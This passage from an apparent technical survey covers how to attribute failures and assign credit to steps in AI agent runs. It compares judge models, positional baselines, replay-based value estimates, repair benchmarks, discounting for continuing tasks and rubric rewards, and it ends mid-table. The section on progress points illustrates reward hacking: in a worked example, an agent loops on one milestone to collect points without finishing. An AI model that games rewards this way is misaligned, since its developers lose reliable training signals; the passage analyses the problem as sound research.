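Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to trace a bad result to the decision behind it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player decided how many of five aircraft to use for attack and how many for defense. One AI advised on attack and another on defense. Early decisions affected what the player could do later, because a launched aircraft could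 operate for only two minutes.

Parakh and Feigh looked at how players changed their strategy after a bad game. Players often revised decisions that had little to do with the result, and tended to blame one of the two advisers. This is only indirect evidence about annotators, because the researchers inferred blame from later play rather than asking anyone to label a record. The players also had 30 seconds for each decision, while an annotator can reread a run at leisure.

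### Scoring well without understanding the run

A judge can match many labels by learning where in a run they tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step on failures from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. On three sets of runs, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time without using the content of the runs.

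The rule did so well because of how Naagarajan and Streif assigned the labels. They replayed each run's changes to the database and looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Usually there was no such change, because the agent had stopped before finishing. In those cases, they labeled the point where it gave up, which is normally at the end of the run.

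The largest sample had 596 failures by one agent, and replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

In Who&When, the best position-based rule scores only 12% on Magentic-One's runs and 16% on the others. The figures of 67–96% therefore don't apply to this benchmark, although Canale and Soulis cite them as if they applied to existing benchmarks in general.

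Mistral Small, an open language model, did worse than the last-step rule on the τ-bench runs, partly because its answers reflected a different definition of "decisive" from the labels. It matched 41% of the labels in one set and 5% in another. After Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up if it stopped early, it matched 85% and 31%. Its original answers may have been sensible choices of an earlier cause.

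Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the *positional lift*, which is a judge's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only a step's position. On the Who&When runs by algorithm-generated teams, published step accuracies range from 12.5% to 51.6%, and always naming the first step scores 15.9%. The lift therefore ranges from about −3 to +36 points. The weakest method would have done better by always naming the first step, and the strongest must be using something other than position.

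Their replay test also shows that failure can be inevitable for any agent or only for the agent doing the task. The test checks whether any sequence of correct actions could still reach the goal, whoever takes them. On SWE-bench Verified, only 7.6% of one coding agent's failures included a step that made the goal unreachable, probably because a coding agent can usually undo an edit. In the Matplotlib run, however, the agent was almost certain to fail after step 6, although it had done nothing irreversible.

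Other cues come from the way researchers create failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose designers add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error at one chosen step. In 310 of 311 runs by a text-game agent, that step was the last one with any written reasoning. Always naming the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

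Xu and Gao then trained two open models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. To find out what the models had learned, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error and left the error unchanged. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9.

The wording of an injected error can also reveal it. A simple classifier, given the reasoning at each step in isolation, detected every error in the text-game runs. It still detected 95.2% in runs by a second system, where the reasoning usually continued to the end. The classifier never compared steps, so it couldn't have relied on contradictions between a step and an earlier one.

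Natural failures are harder to spot this way. On AFTraj, another benchmark, which contains both injected and natural failures, a classifier that read only the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier scored higher on injected failures (65.7% to 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%), so a different mix of the two would have broken the tie.

The choice of metric can also hide a poor method. Aegis, a benchmark that asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation, gives partial credit. Under that scoring, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

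High scores from trained judges therefore need checks of this kind. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that matched 63.3% of step labels, compared with 20.5% for a language model that read the whole record at once. This large gain in agreement doesn't show whether the trained model would still find the error if the surrounding text changed.

### Judges against measured value

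Shen and colleagues compared their value curves with judges' answers. They gave four OpenAI models the Traverse instructions for finding the first mistake, along with the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones. A human engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 30 of the failures and the same ten successes.

| Reader | Found no mistake in a failed run | Found a mistake in a successful run | Tested labels with no measured drop in value |
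|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Human engineer | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The four OpenAI judges gave 188 answers on the failed runs, and only 7 named the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell the most. Another 67 named an earlier step, 88 named a later one, and 26 found no mistake. Of the later steps, 43 came after the point of no return. The agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at all at 107 of the 162 steps the judges named (66%).

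The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of 57 runs. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52, but they are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The human engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 15 of the 30 failed runs they both judged.

The judges did better than the figure of 7 in 188 suggests. Repeating Shen and colleagues' schedule would find the same step only 28% of the time, so even a judge that always named the true largest drop would often miss the estimated one. Choosing steps at random would have produced about three matches. On a more lenient measure, an average of 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of a GPT-6 judge's label, compared with 4% for a random step.

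The 66% also has to be interpreted carefully, because an estimate from 16 continuations on each side can easily miss a drop of 0.1. In addition, a run that has passed its point of no return has almost no value left to lose, so a label after that point will usually show no drop, even if the step was a bad mistake. Still, only 4 of the 95 different steps that Shen and colleagues tested had a measured drop of at least 0.2.

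The GPT-6 judges seem to have been too quick to find fault with successful runs. Agents often recover from their errors, so a successful run can contain a real mistake, but the engineer found a mistake in only one of the ten successes. On runs by the weaker agent, the judges flagged all ten successes.

This matters for any program that restarts a run at the step a judge names. Shen and colleagues estimate that such a program would lower the main agent's success rate of 0.44 by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. It would often restart failing runs too late, and with a GPT-6 judge it would also abandon many runs that were going to succeed.

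The ranking of judges can change with the scoring method. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that Shen and colleagues added for contrast, ranked first on agreement with other judges' labels but fourth on how much of the loss lay near the step it named.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis don't use labels. Their benchmark, ReplayRCA, simulates an online retailer where agents refund customers, cancel orders and correct stock records. In one type of task, the agent must find the current refund policy, notice a memo that changes some delivery dates, and pay the right amount on each order. A program then compares the final records with the correct result.

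A judge reads a run that it knows failed and proposes one replacement action at one step. The judge's score is how much more often the agent succeeds with the replacement than when rerun from the same step with the original action. The judge can't pass advice to the agent, because the system removes or shortens free text in the replacement action.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps and which the agents rarely avoided on a second try. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

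When Canale and Soulis went back to a random step and repeated the original action as a control, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a judge that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

The models' ranking means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they used up the output limit without answering. With a higher limit and the top setting, Haiku's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have placed it fourth.

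Individual diagnoses varied more than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, its average score changed by 3.5 points, but its scores on individual failures changed by an average of 21 points. It chose a different step in 26% of the failures.

The table shows what the 13 models proposed for one failed refund task. In the original run, the agent's message to the customer at step 43 explained the compensation incompletely or not at all.

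| Models | Step | Replacement action | Success after replacement | Success after original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

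The run could have been rescued at either step 34 or step 43, but a benchmark with one label per run would have accepted only one of them. The choice of order at step 34 may also have mattered, though five continuations are too few to be sure. Gemini's proposal made things worse, but a benchmark that accepted answers within one step of the label would have counted it as correct.

Always choosing the last step didn't work well here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose which step to replace, but only +28.1 when it had to replace the last one.

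Canale and Soulis also checked how the models would have ranked if the label for each failure had been the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked eighth on repair, would have come first. Agreement with other models was still somewhat informative, since diagnoses at the most popular step averaged +48.1, compared with +30.5 for diagnoses at other steps.

A second test measured whether models that can explain a failure can also prevent one. The models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the 62 failures fell from +45.2 to +30.6. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. For the other three models that took both tests, the two scores did not clearly differ.

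These results come from one simulated business, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The score may also give a judge no credit for finding one of two separate corrections that a run needs, because making only that correction wouldn't fix the run.

### What labels can still do

A label can identify bad work that did no harm. If an agent skips the final check on a tax form that is already correct, its chance of success doesn't change, and neither a value curve nor a replacement action will show a problem. A reader can still see that the agent should have checked. The step the engineer labeled in the SymPy run may be another example, since it didn't measurably lower the agent's chance of success.

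Readers can also compare a run with good practice, and so notice bad habits that value changes miss because every run shares them.

Labeling doesn't require replaying a run, so researchers can label even runs they can't rebuild. Even at 27 minutes per failure, reading takes fewer resources than running hundreds of continuations.

Canale and Soulis give another reason for keeping labels: a good place to repair a run may not be where the trouble began. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would save the run. An operator could use either repair, but a developer who wants to prevent the same failure needs to know about step 5. Canale and Soulis accept that a study of why agents fail needs labels as well as replay.

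Most of these arguments support labeling errors, which is a weaker claim than saying one error decided the outcome. Annotators could mark every error they find, and the effect of each could be measured separately. In TRAIL, a benchmark that allows several errors per run, Naagarajan and Streif counted an average of four marked errors per run across 143 runs. Because 81.1% of the runs had more than one, a single label per run would often miss errors.

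Labels might also save compute by showing where to start replaying. Shen and colleagues simulated a search that tested GPT-6.1 Sol's label first and accepted it if the drop at that step was at least 0.25. The search accepted the label in only 40 of 940 runs, and the average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255. Judges' choices were more useful in ReplayRCA, perhaps because the failures there often came from an overlooked fact that a careful reader could find in the record.

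## Why a missing endpoint makes contribution hard to define

Every method described so far measures a step against a final result, such as a patch that passes its tests or a refund of the right amount. A lot of real work never produces such a result, or produces it too late to be useful. A company might have an agent run a shop for years and still want to know whether buying a freezer last month was a good decision.

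A fixed end turns the last value in a run from a forecast into a fact. The value changes of a finished run add up to Y − V(h_0), where Y is the known outcome. After t steps of unfinished work, they add up only to

V(h_t) − V(h_0),

and V(h_t) is still a forecast. A fixed end also gives all the steps the same finishing line. Without one, an analyst could count the consequences of one decision over a week and those of another over a year, and the two credits would not be comparable.

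Some work has no endpoint because it is ongoing. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) calls this a *continuing task* and gives the examples of managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature in a data center. In other work, the goal changes along the way, as when a customer asks for a refund and then decides on an exchange. The conversation ends, but its early steps served a goal that nobody will score. In research, an agent may finish its report years before the report's worth becomes clear.

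### What a freezer is worth

In a hypothetical example, a shop agent spends 10 on a freezer in week 0. Compared with a shop that never buys one, the shop earns nothing extra that week and 2 extra in every later week. If r_k is the freezer's net effect on the shop's money in week k, then r_0 = −10 and every later r_k is 2.

With a deadline at week T, the purchase is worth

W_T = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T = 2T − 10.

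The freezer's contribution is −2 with a four-week deadline, zero with a five-week deadline and +10 with a ten-week deadline. A deadline also makes late purchases look worse. If the owner judges the agent on its total after ten weeks, a freezer bought with three weeks left contributes −4, so the agent has a reason to stop investing well before the end.

*Discounting* removes the deadline but gives less weight to later money. Each week's earnings count for γ times as much as the previous week's, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

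W_γ = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = 2γ/(1 − γ) − 10.

The purchase is worth −2 with a factor of 0.8, zero with γ = 10/12, or 0.833, and +8 with 0.9. An owner who pays 20% interest a week would use a factor of 0.833, since 1 divided by 1.2 is 0.833. Few owners pay that much, so if a lower factor makes the freezer look like a mistake, the factor is more likely to be the mistake than the freezer.

The third option is the *average reward*, the long-run rate of earnings per week:

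r̄ = lim (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T)/(T + 1) = lim (2T − 10)/(T + 1) = 2, as T grows without limit.

The price doesn't affect the long-run rate because the calculation spreads it over an endless number of weeks. A freezer that cost 10,000 would have the same rate, although the shop would need 5,000 weeks, or about 96 years, to earn the money back. The price does affect the rate if the shop pays it repeatedly. If each freezer costs 10 and lasts 20 weeks before the agent replaces it, the rate is 2 − 10/20 = 1.5.

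To keep track of one-off costs, researchers add up how far each week's reward lies above or below the average. The total is the *differential value* of the starting situation s:

D(s) = (r_0 − r̄) + (r_1 − r̄) + (r_2 − r̄) + …

If the rewards are random, D(s) is the expected total. For the shop without a freezer, D is −12, because week 0 falls 12 short of the average and every later week equals it. The 12 is the price plus the 2 that a shop with a freezer would have earned that week.

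| Method | Result for the purchase | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week deadline | −2 | All earnings after week 4 |
| Ten-week deadline | +10 | All earnings after week 10 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | −2 | Most of the later earnings: those after week 10 make up 11% of the discounted earnings |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | +8 | Less of the later earnings: those after week 10 make up 35% |
| Average reward | +2 a week | The price, however high |
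| Differential value | −12 | The long-run gain of 2 a week |

Differential values also give a credit for each step:

r_t − r̄ + D(situation after) − D(situation before).

Suppose the agent's policy is to buy a freezer whenever the shop has none. The purchase then gets a credit of −10 − 2 + 0 + 12 = 0 because the agent always makes it, just as reading the bug report got zero credit in an earlier example. Waiting a week before buying gets 0 − 2 − 12 + 12 = −2, which is the week's lost earnings. The credits so far add up to the total earnings above or below average, plus the change in D from the first situation to the latest. The latest D remains a forecast as long as the shop stays open.

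### The argument over discounting

Discounting is the usual choice for training on continuing tasks because it keeps the sum of endless rewards finite. Naik and colleagues argue that it doesn't properly define what the agent should learn. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every situation. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each situation. A large system has to use a model with a limited number of parameters, so it may have to accept worse results in some situations to get better results in others. One policy might do better when the shelves are full and another when they are empty, and the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

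To compare the two, one has to decide how much each situation counts. Counting only the opening week gives too much importance to a period that the shop will never return to. The more natural choice is to weight each situation by d(s), the share of time the agent spends in it. But then the discount factor drops out:

(1 − γ) Σ d(s) v_γ(s) = r̄,

where v_γ(s) is the discounted value of situation s. If the starting situation follows the long-run shares, so does every later one, and the expected reward is r̄ at every step. The discounted sum is therefore r̄/(1 − γ), and ranking policies by it is the same as ranking them by average reward.

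Common algorithms instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in each situation, so the discount factor does affect their choices. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the start, and the larger reward arrives on the fifth. The route with the larger reward averages 0.4 per step and the other 0.2, but an algorithm with a discount factor γ below about 0.84 chooses the smaller reward, because 2γ⁴ is then less than 1.

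Naik and colleagues accept that a discount factor close enough to 1 would solve this, because above some threshold the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average reward. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance, and most learning algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1. Naik and colleagues also accept that discounting may be useful as part of an algorithm whose real objective is the average reward.

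Later work mostly agrees with them but objects less strongly to discounting. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats their argument but accepts that discounting with a factor near 1 works, particularly when the best action is much better than the alternatives. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, object to discounting in environments that have no inherent reason for it. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to an owner who pays interest or a shop that may close in any given week. They prefer average reward partly because it leads to a family of stricter criteria that Veinott proposed in 1969. These criteria compare policies by average reward first and use differential value to break ties. An agent offered the same freezer at 10 and at 12 would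 then pick the cheaper one, even though the long-run average reward is the same.

This dispute is about how to choose a policy, and its conclusion doesn't directly apply to crediting a single action. The shop is without a freezer only once, so that situation's share of the long run is zero, and an objective weighted by long-run shares gives no weight to the decision the owner is asking about. Average reward may be the right objective for training an agent that runs a shop, but measuring what one purchase contributed still requires differential values or a stated horizon.

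### A step limit is a chosen endpoint

Naik and colleagues describe tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only". The coding runs that Shen and colleagues studied are much shorter, but their endpoint was also partly a choice, because the researchers limited the agent to 100 steps.

To test how much the step limit affected the results, Shen and colleagues repeated the rough screening on the first ten runs of each agent, but gave the agent a full 100 steps from every point instead of the steps it had left.

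| Position of the largest drop with the full budget | Main agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Within three steps of its original position | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Later | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The screening is noisy and usually locates a drop only to within five or ten steps. But noise alone would have moved some drops earlier, and all 14 changes were to a later step. Luck could still explain the main agent's four changes, but the weaker agent's ten are hard to explain that way.

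In the Matplotlib run, the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. The search for the wrong class therefore looks less final when the agent has more time to change course. However, this run's chance of success was low throughout, and the shift could be noise. In one of the weaker agent's runs on SymPy, the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 100.

In six of the 20 runs, two by the main agent and four by the weaker one, the largest drop moved to the last step. Given 100 more steps from just before the end, these agents could still have succeeded. Shen and colleagues therefore interpret a late drop as a task "lost under the remaining budget" and not as evidence of bad reasoning alone.

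The effect depends on how the original run ended. Continuations of the main agent's runs used up their steps 62% of the time if the original run had hit the limit, but only 6% of the time if the agent had submitted a patch.

Restoring the full budget still leaves an endpoint, but one that moves with the restart. An agent that restarts at step 90 with 100 more steps can use 190, while one that restarts at step 10 can use only 110. Steps wasted before the restart don't reduce the number left after it, which by itself tends to push the losses later. With either limit, the measured position of the drop depends on the time allowed. The fixed limit suits a controller that has only 100 steps, and the moving one is closer to the situation of a developer who could allow more.

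An agent can also choose its own endpoint. In nine of the weaker agent's 60 runs, the largest drop in the estimated chance of success came at the last step, when the agent submitted its patch. In one of these, a run on Sphinx, the estimate was still about 0.91 just before submission. That submission counts as decisive because it ended a run that would probably have succeeded if the agent had continued from the previous step in its usual way.

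### How an approaching end magnifies late events

A football match has a fixed end that both teams know, so it shows clearly how the time left affects the credit for an event. *A Bayesian Approach to In-Game Win Probability* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2021) estimates a team's chance of winning by predicting how many goals each side will score in the remaining time and adding them to the current score.

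The same approach works for an invented match between two equal teams that each score 1.35 goals a match on average, at random times. When the score is level, a goal raises the scoring team's chance of winning by exactly the chance that both teams will score the same number of goals in the rest of the match, because in those cases the goal turns a draw into a win. That chance grows as the time left shrinks.

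| Minutes left | Gain from a goal at a level score | Gain from a goal when already one ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A goal that breaks a tie matters more as the end of a match approaches, but a second goal then adds almost nothing. Robberechts and colleagues note that a one-goal lead with no time left is as decisive as a five-goal lead. Events that need time to take effect also matter less near the end. In their model, a red card carries a larger penalty when it comes early, because the team plays one player short for the rest of the match. A freezer bought just before a deadline is worth less for the same reason.

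One of their examples is the last day of the 2011/12 English season, when Manchester City had to beat Queens Park Rangers to win the title. City began with about an 80% chance of doing so, fell behind in the 66th minute and were still a goal down when injury time began, but scored twice and won. Value changes give those two goals most of the credit. If the referee had added an hour, the same goals would have received much less credit.

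Errors in how a model handles time can also produce false credit. Robberechts and colleagues found that a popular model of American football gives a team in a tied game a 50% chance of winning with 5:01 left and 76.69% with 5:00 left. Any play that used up that second would receive about 27 percentage points of credit. Their own model avoids such jumps by letting its settings change only slightly from one minute to the next. A value model for agents would need similar care if it treated different parts of the step budget separately.

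In a shop, the reporting date serves as the endpoint. If the owner adds up the accounts tomorrow, a sale today counts in full, but a repair that will save money next month counts only as a cost.

### When the request changes

According to Rana, Man and colleagues, most agent benchmarks keep the goal fixed. Their benchmark, *AgentChangeBench* (2025), has 315 tasks from banking, retail and airlines in which the customer's goal changes during the conversation. New goals often build on old ones. In an example from *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), a customer still wants a chair but now asks for extra features.

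Suppose an agent can book a non-refundable ticket for Friday or a refundable one that costs a little more. With the original request, the non-refundable ticket succeeds 95% of the time and the refundable one 90%, because the higher price sometimes exceeds the budget. The agent books the non-refundable ticket, and the customer then moves the trip to Saturday. The chance of success is now 10%, but with the refundable ticket it would still be 90%.

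The agent's choice of the non-refundable ticket was better than the alternative by 0.05 under the original request, but worse by 0.80 under the final one. We can also treat the customer as part of the environment and allow for changes of mind in advance. If one customer in ten changes the date, the non-refundable ticket succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, which is 0.035 less than the alternative. This third figure is the fairest basis for judging or training the agent, which couldn't know what this customer would do. Calculating it requires knowing how often customers change their minds. If fewer than about 6% do, the non-refundable ticket is the better choice.

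If nobody has data on that, one can split the sum of value changes at the moment of the change. With g for the old goal, g′ for the new one and s for the step at which the request changed, the total is

[V_g(h_s) − V_g(h_0)] + [V_g′(h_s) − V_g(h_s)] + [Y_g′ − V_g′(h_s)].

The middle bracket is the effect of changing the goal, and none of it is due to any action the agent took at that moment. The total again equals the outcome minus the starting value. But V_g(h_s) can never be checked against an outcome, because nobody finds out whether the agent would have met the original request.

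*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system for research and other complex work that handles changes in a similar way. If a user's message materially changes the objective, the system starts a new "task contract" and carries over any earlier work that is still valid. The objective may also need to change because a source shows that the original premise was wrong.

Some of the loss after a change may still be the agent's fault. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy stayed about the same when researchers lengthened a conversation with repeated turns, but fell when they instead added more changes of intent. Training on such conversations raised the score from 64.0 to 76.0, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares each conversation with a control that gives the model the task in a single turn. A similar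 control would help assign credit. If an agent with the same files does much better when it receives the final request in one message, the loss comes from how it handled the change, not from earlier work that no longer fits.

### When the verdict comes years later

Suppose a research agent recommends a material for batteries. Experts would have given the project a 10% chance of leading to a useful product at the start of the run, and they give it 30% at the end. Five years later, a manufacturer adopts the material, which brings the probability to 100%. The agent's steps account for 20 percentage points of the increase. The other 70 come from events after the run, including the work of other laboratories and the price of competing materials.

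That division is accurate only if the 30% forecast is. If the experts misread the agent's data and should have said 60%, the agent's steps should be credited with 0.50 instead of 0.20. The later success doesn't show which figure was right, since it could easily have happened under either. To check the forecast, one would have to collect many projects that the experts rated at 30% and see how many succeeded, which could take longer than the agent stays in use.

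Anyone who assigns credit for unfinished work therefore has to state the horizon and the assumed goal, and may need to revise the credit when either changes or when better information arrives. For example, the +10 for the freezer is a forecast for ten weeks. If the freezer breaks down for good after six weeks of earnings, the credit falls to +2.

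## Substitutes for a final result

When a task has no final result, or the result is years away, researchers can measure something sooner and credit each step with its effect on it. The substitute may be what happens shortly after the step, progress during the task, early signs that predict the distant result, a running total such as money, or a change in how teammates behave.

### What happens in the next ten actions

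Goals are rare in football, so the final score gives little information about any one pass. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, therefore measure how each action changes what is likely to happen soon. Their method is called VAEP, for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities. Let P_score(S) be the probability that a team scores within the next ten actions from situation S, and P_concede(S) the probability that it concedes. An action that changes the situation from S_{i−1} to S_i has the value

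V(a_i) = [P_score(S_i) − P_score(S_{i−1})] − [P_concede(S_i) − P_concede(S_{i−1})].

The probabilities come from a model fitted to past seasons. Its inputs are the last three actions, the score and the time.

One example is Barcelona's last goal against Real Madrid in December 2017. The attack began with about a 3% chance of a goal. Lionel Messi dribbled past a defender, which raised the chance to 8%, and then passed backwards to Aleix Vidal, which raised it to 17%. Vidal scored, so the dribble gets +0.05, the pass +0.09 and the shot +0.83. If Vidal had missed, his shot would have got −0.17.

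That goal made the score 3–0 in the 93rd minute, so win probability would give the whole attack almost no credit. Because VAEP uses a short window, its ratings depend little on whether the match is already decided. This helps in rating players, but it also means VAEP can't show which actions decided the match.

The window also leaves out slow effects, such as tiring an opponent. VAEP covers only actions on the ball, so a defender who discourages a pass by standing in the right place gets no credit. With AI agents, a short window could miss the most important mistakes. In the Matplotlib run, for example, the first explicit sign of failure came 25 steps after the search for the wrong class.

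Nobody knows the true value of a pass, so Decroos and colleagues could check only their model's probabilities. Only 1.5% of situations led to a goal for the team with the ball within ten actions. The model's average squared error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0163 for always predicting the average. As with other fitted value models, good predictions don't guarantee that the differences between them are accurate. *Forecasting Events in Soccer Matches Through Language* (2024) scored the same Barcelona attack with another model and the same ten-action window. The two models' scores agreed for most actions, including the shot, but not for the dribble.

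### Points for progress

Another option is to score the agent against a *rubric*, a list of things that should happen on the way to a goal. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics because small agents almost never succeed early in training. In its sample of runs by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of runs on the same task contained no success. GRPO compares outcomes within a group, so it gives no credit to any step when every run in the group fails. Yet human annotators and a language model found useful information in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs.

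Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task, with three kinds of items. *Evidence* items are relevant facts that a step might reveal, *execution* items are things the task requires, and *invalidity* items are commands that the environment can't carry out. If the task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet, these might include finding the mug, heating it, and typing a malformed command. Steps earn points for matching the first two kinds of items and lose points for matching the third.

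Zhang and colleagues combine two rewards. The *foundational* reward, r^F, pays every time a step satisfies an item and includes the penalties. The *breakthrough* reward pays only the first time. If Φ_t is the total value of the positive items satisfied by step t, the combined reward is

r_t = (1 − λ) r^F_t + λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}),

with λ = 0.8 in most experiments. If heating the mug is worth 0.2 points, the agent gets 0.2 for doing it once and 0.04 for each repeat. Training adds up the later rewards, including the one for the outcome, and compares actions taken in similar situations, as GiGPO does.

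The table shows average success rates over three training runs. GraphGPO, the strongest competitor, assigns credit using a network built from the situations in all the runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
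| TRCA | 92.0% | 94.5% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

TRCA's lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between training runs, but its lead of about three points on WebShop is more convincing. On seven sets of search questions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% with TRCA and 43.5% with HCAPO, the next best method. Both rewards seem to help, since the 1.5B model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3% when it was trained with only the breakthrough reward. As with the other training methods, better results don't show that the credit for each step is accurate.

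### Collecting points without finishing

Progress points can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. Suppose a task has five milestones worth 0.2 each, a reward of 1 for success, and a limit of 20 steps. A direct approach passes one milestone and succeeds 60% of the time. A thorough approach passes all five but often runs out of steps, so it succeeds only 30% of the time. A third approach passes the same milestone at every step and never finishes.

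| How the points work | Direct | Thorough | Repeats one milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points, only the reward for success | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Points every time | 0.80 | 1.30 | 4.00 |
| Points once per milestone | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Points once, taken back at the end | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the agent gets points every time it reaches a milestone, the useless loop scores highest. Awarding points only once per milestone removes the incentive to loop, but the thorough approach still scores higher than the direct one, even though it fails more often.

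Ng, Harada and Russell found a general solution in 1999. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and make the added reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that training uses. The potential must be zero once the task is over. When we add up the discounted rewards over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) = −Φ(s_0).

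This total is the same for every run from the same starting point, so the points can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some environments.

Value changes are a special case. If the potential is the agent's chance of success and γ is 1, the added reward plus any outcome reward at each step equals the step's value change.

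TRCA's breakthrough reward is also a difference of potentials, but it doesn't meet the condition. It leaves out γ and never subtracts the points later, so a run that passes every milestone and then fails keeps all its points. The foundational reward also gives points for repeats. The high success rates suggest that the agents rarely got stuck collecting points on these tasks, but this isn't guaranteed on other tasks.

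But meeting the condition would defeat the purpose of TRCA. In a group with no successes, the rewards from any situation onwards would add up to minus that situation's potential, whatever the agent did next, so all the actions compared in that situation would get zero credit. To learn anything from such a group, TRCA has to use points that could, in principle, favor the wrong policy.

### Predicting a distant result from early signs

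A rubric depends on someone's opinion of what counts as progress. With records of similar finished cases, one can instead estimate how well early signs predicted the final result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining several early measures into a single forecast.

The method uses two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-run result. The second records the same early measures and the long-run result for other people, but need not record who was treated. Let S be the early measures, X the characteristics that people had beforehand and Y the long-run result. The surrogate index is the average result among people in the second set with the same early measures and characteristics:

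μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-run effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's. With one early measure, S, and a straight-line relationship between S and the long-run outcome, Y, this equals the treatment's effect on S multiplied by the amount Y rises per unit of S.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in Riverside, California. A randomized trial had followed participants for nine years and found that the program raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid this result and built the index using data from three other sites.

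| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
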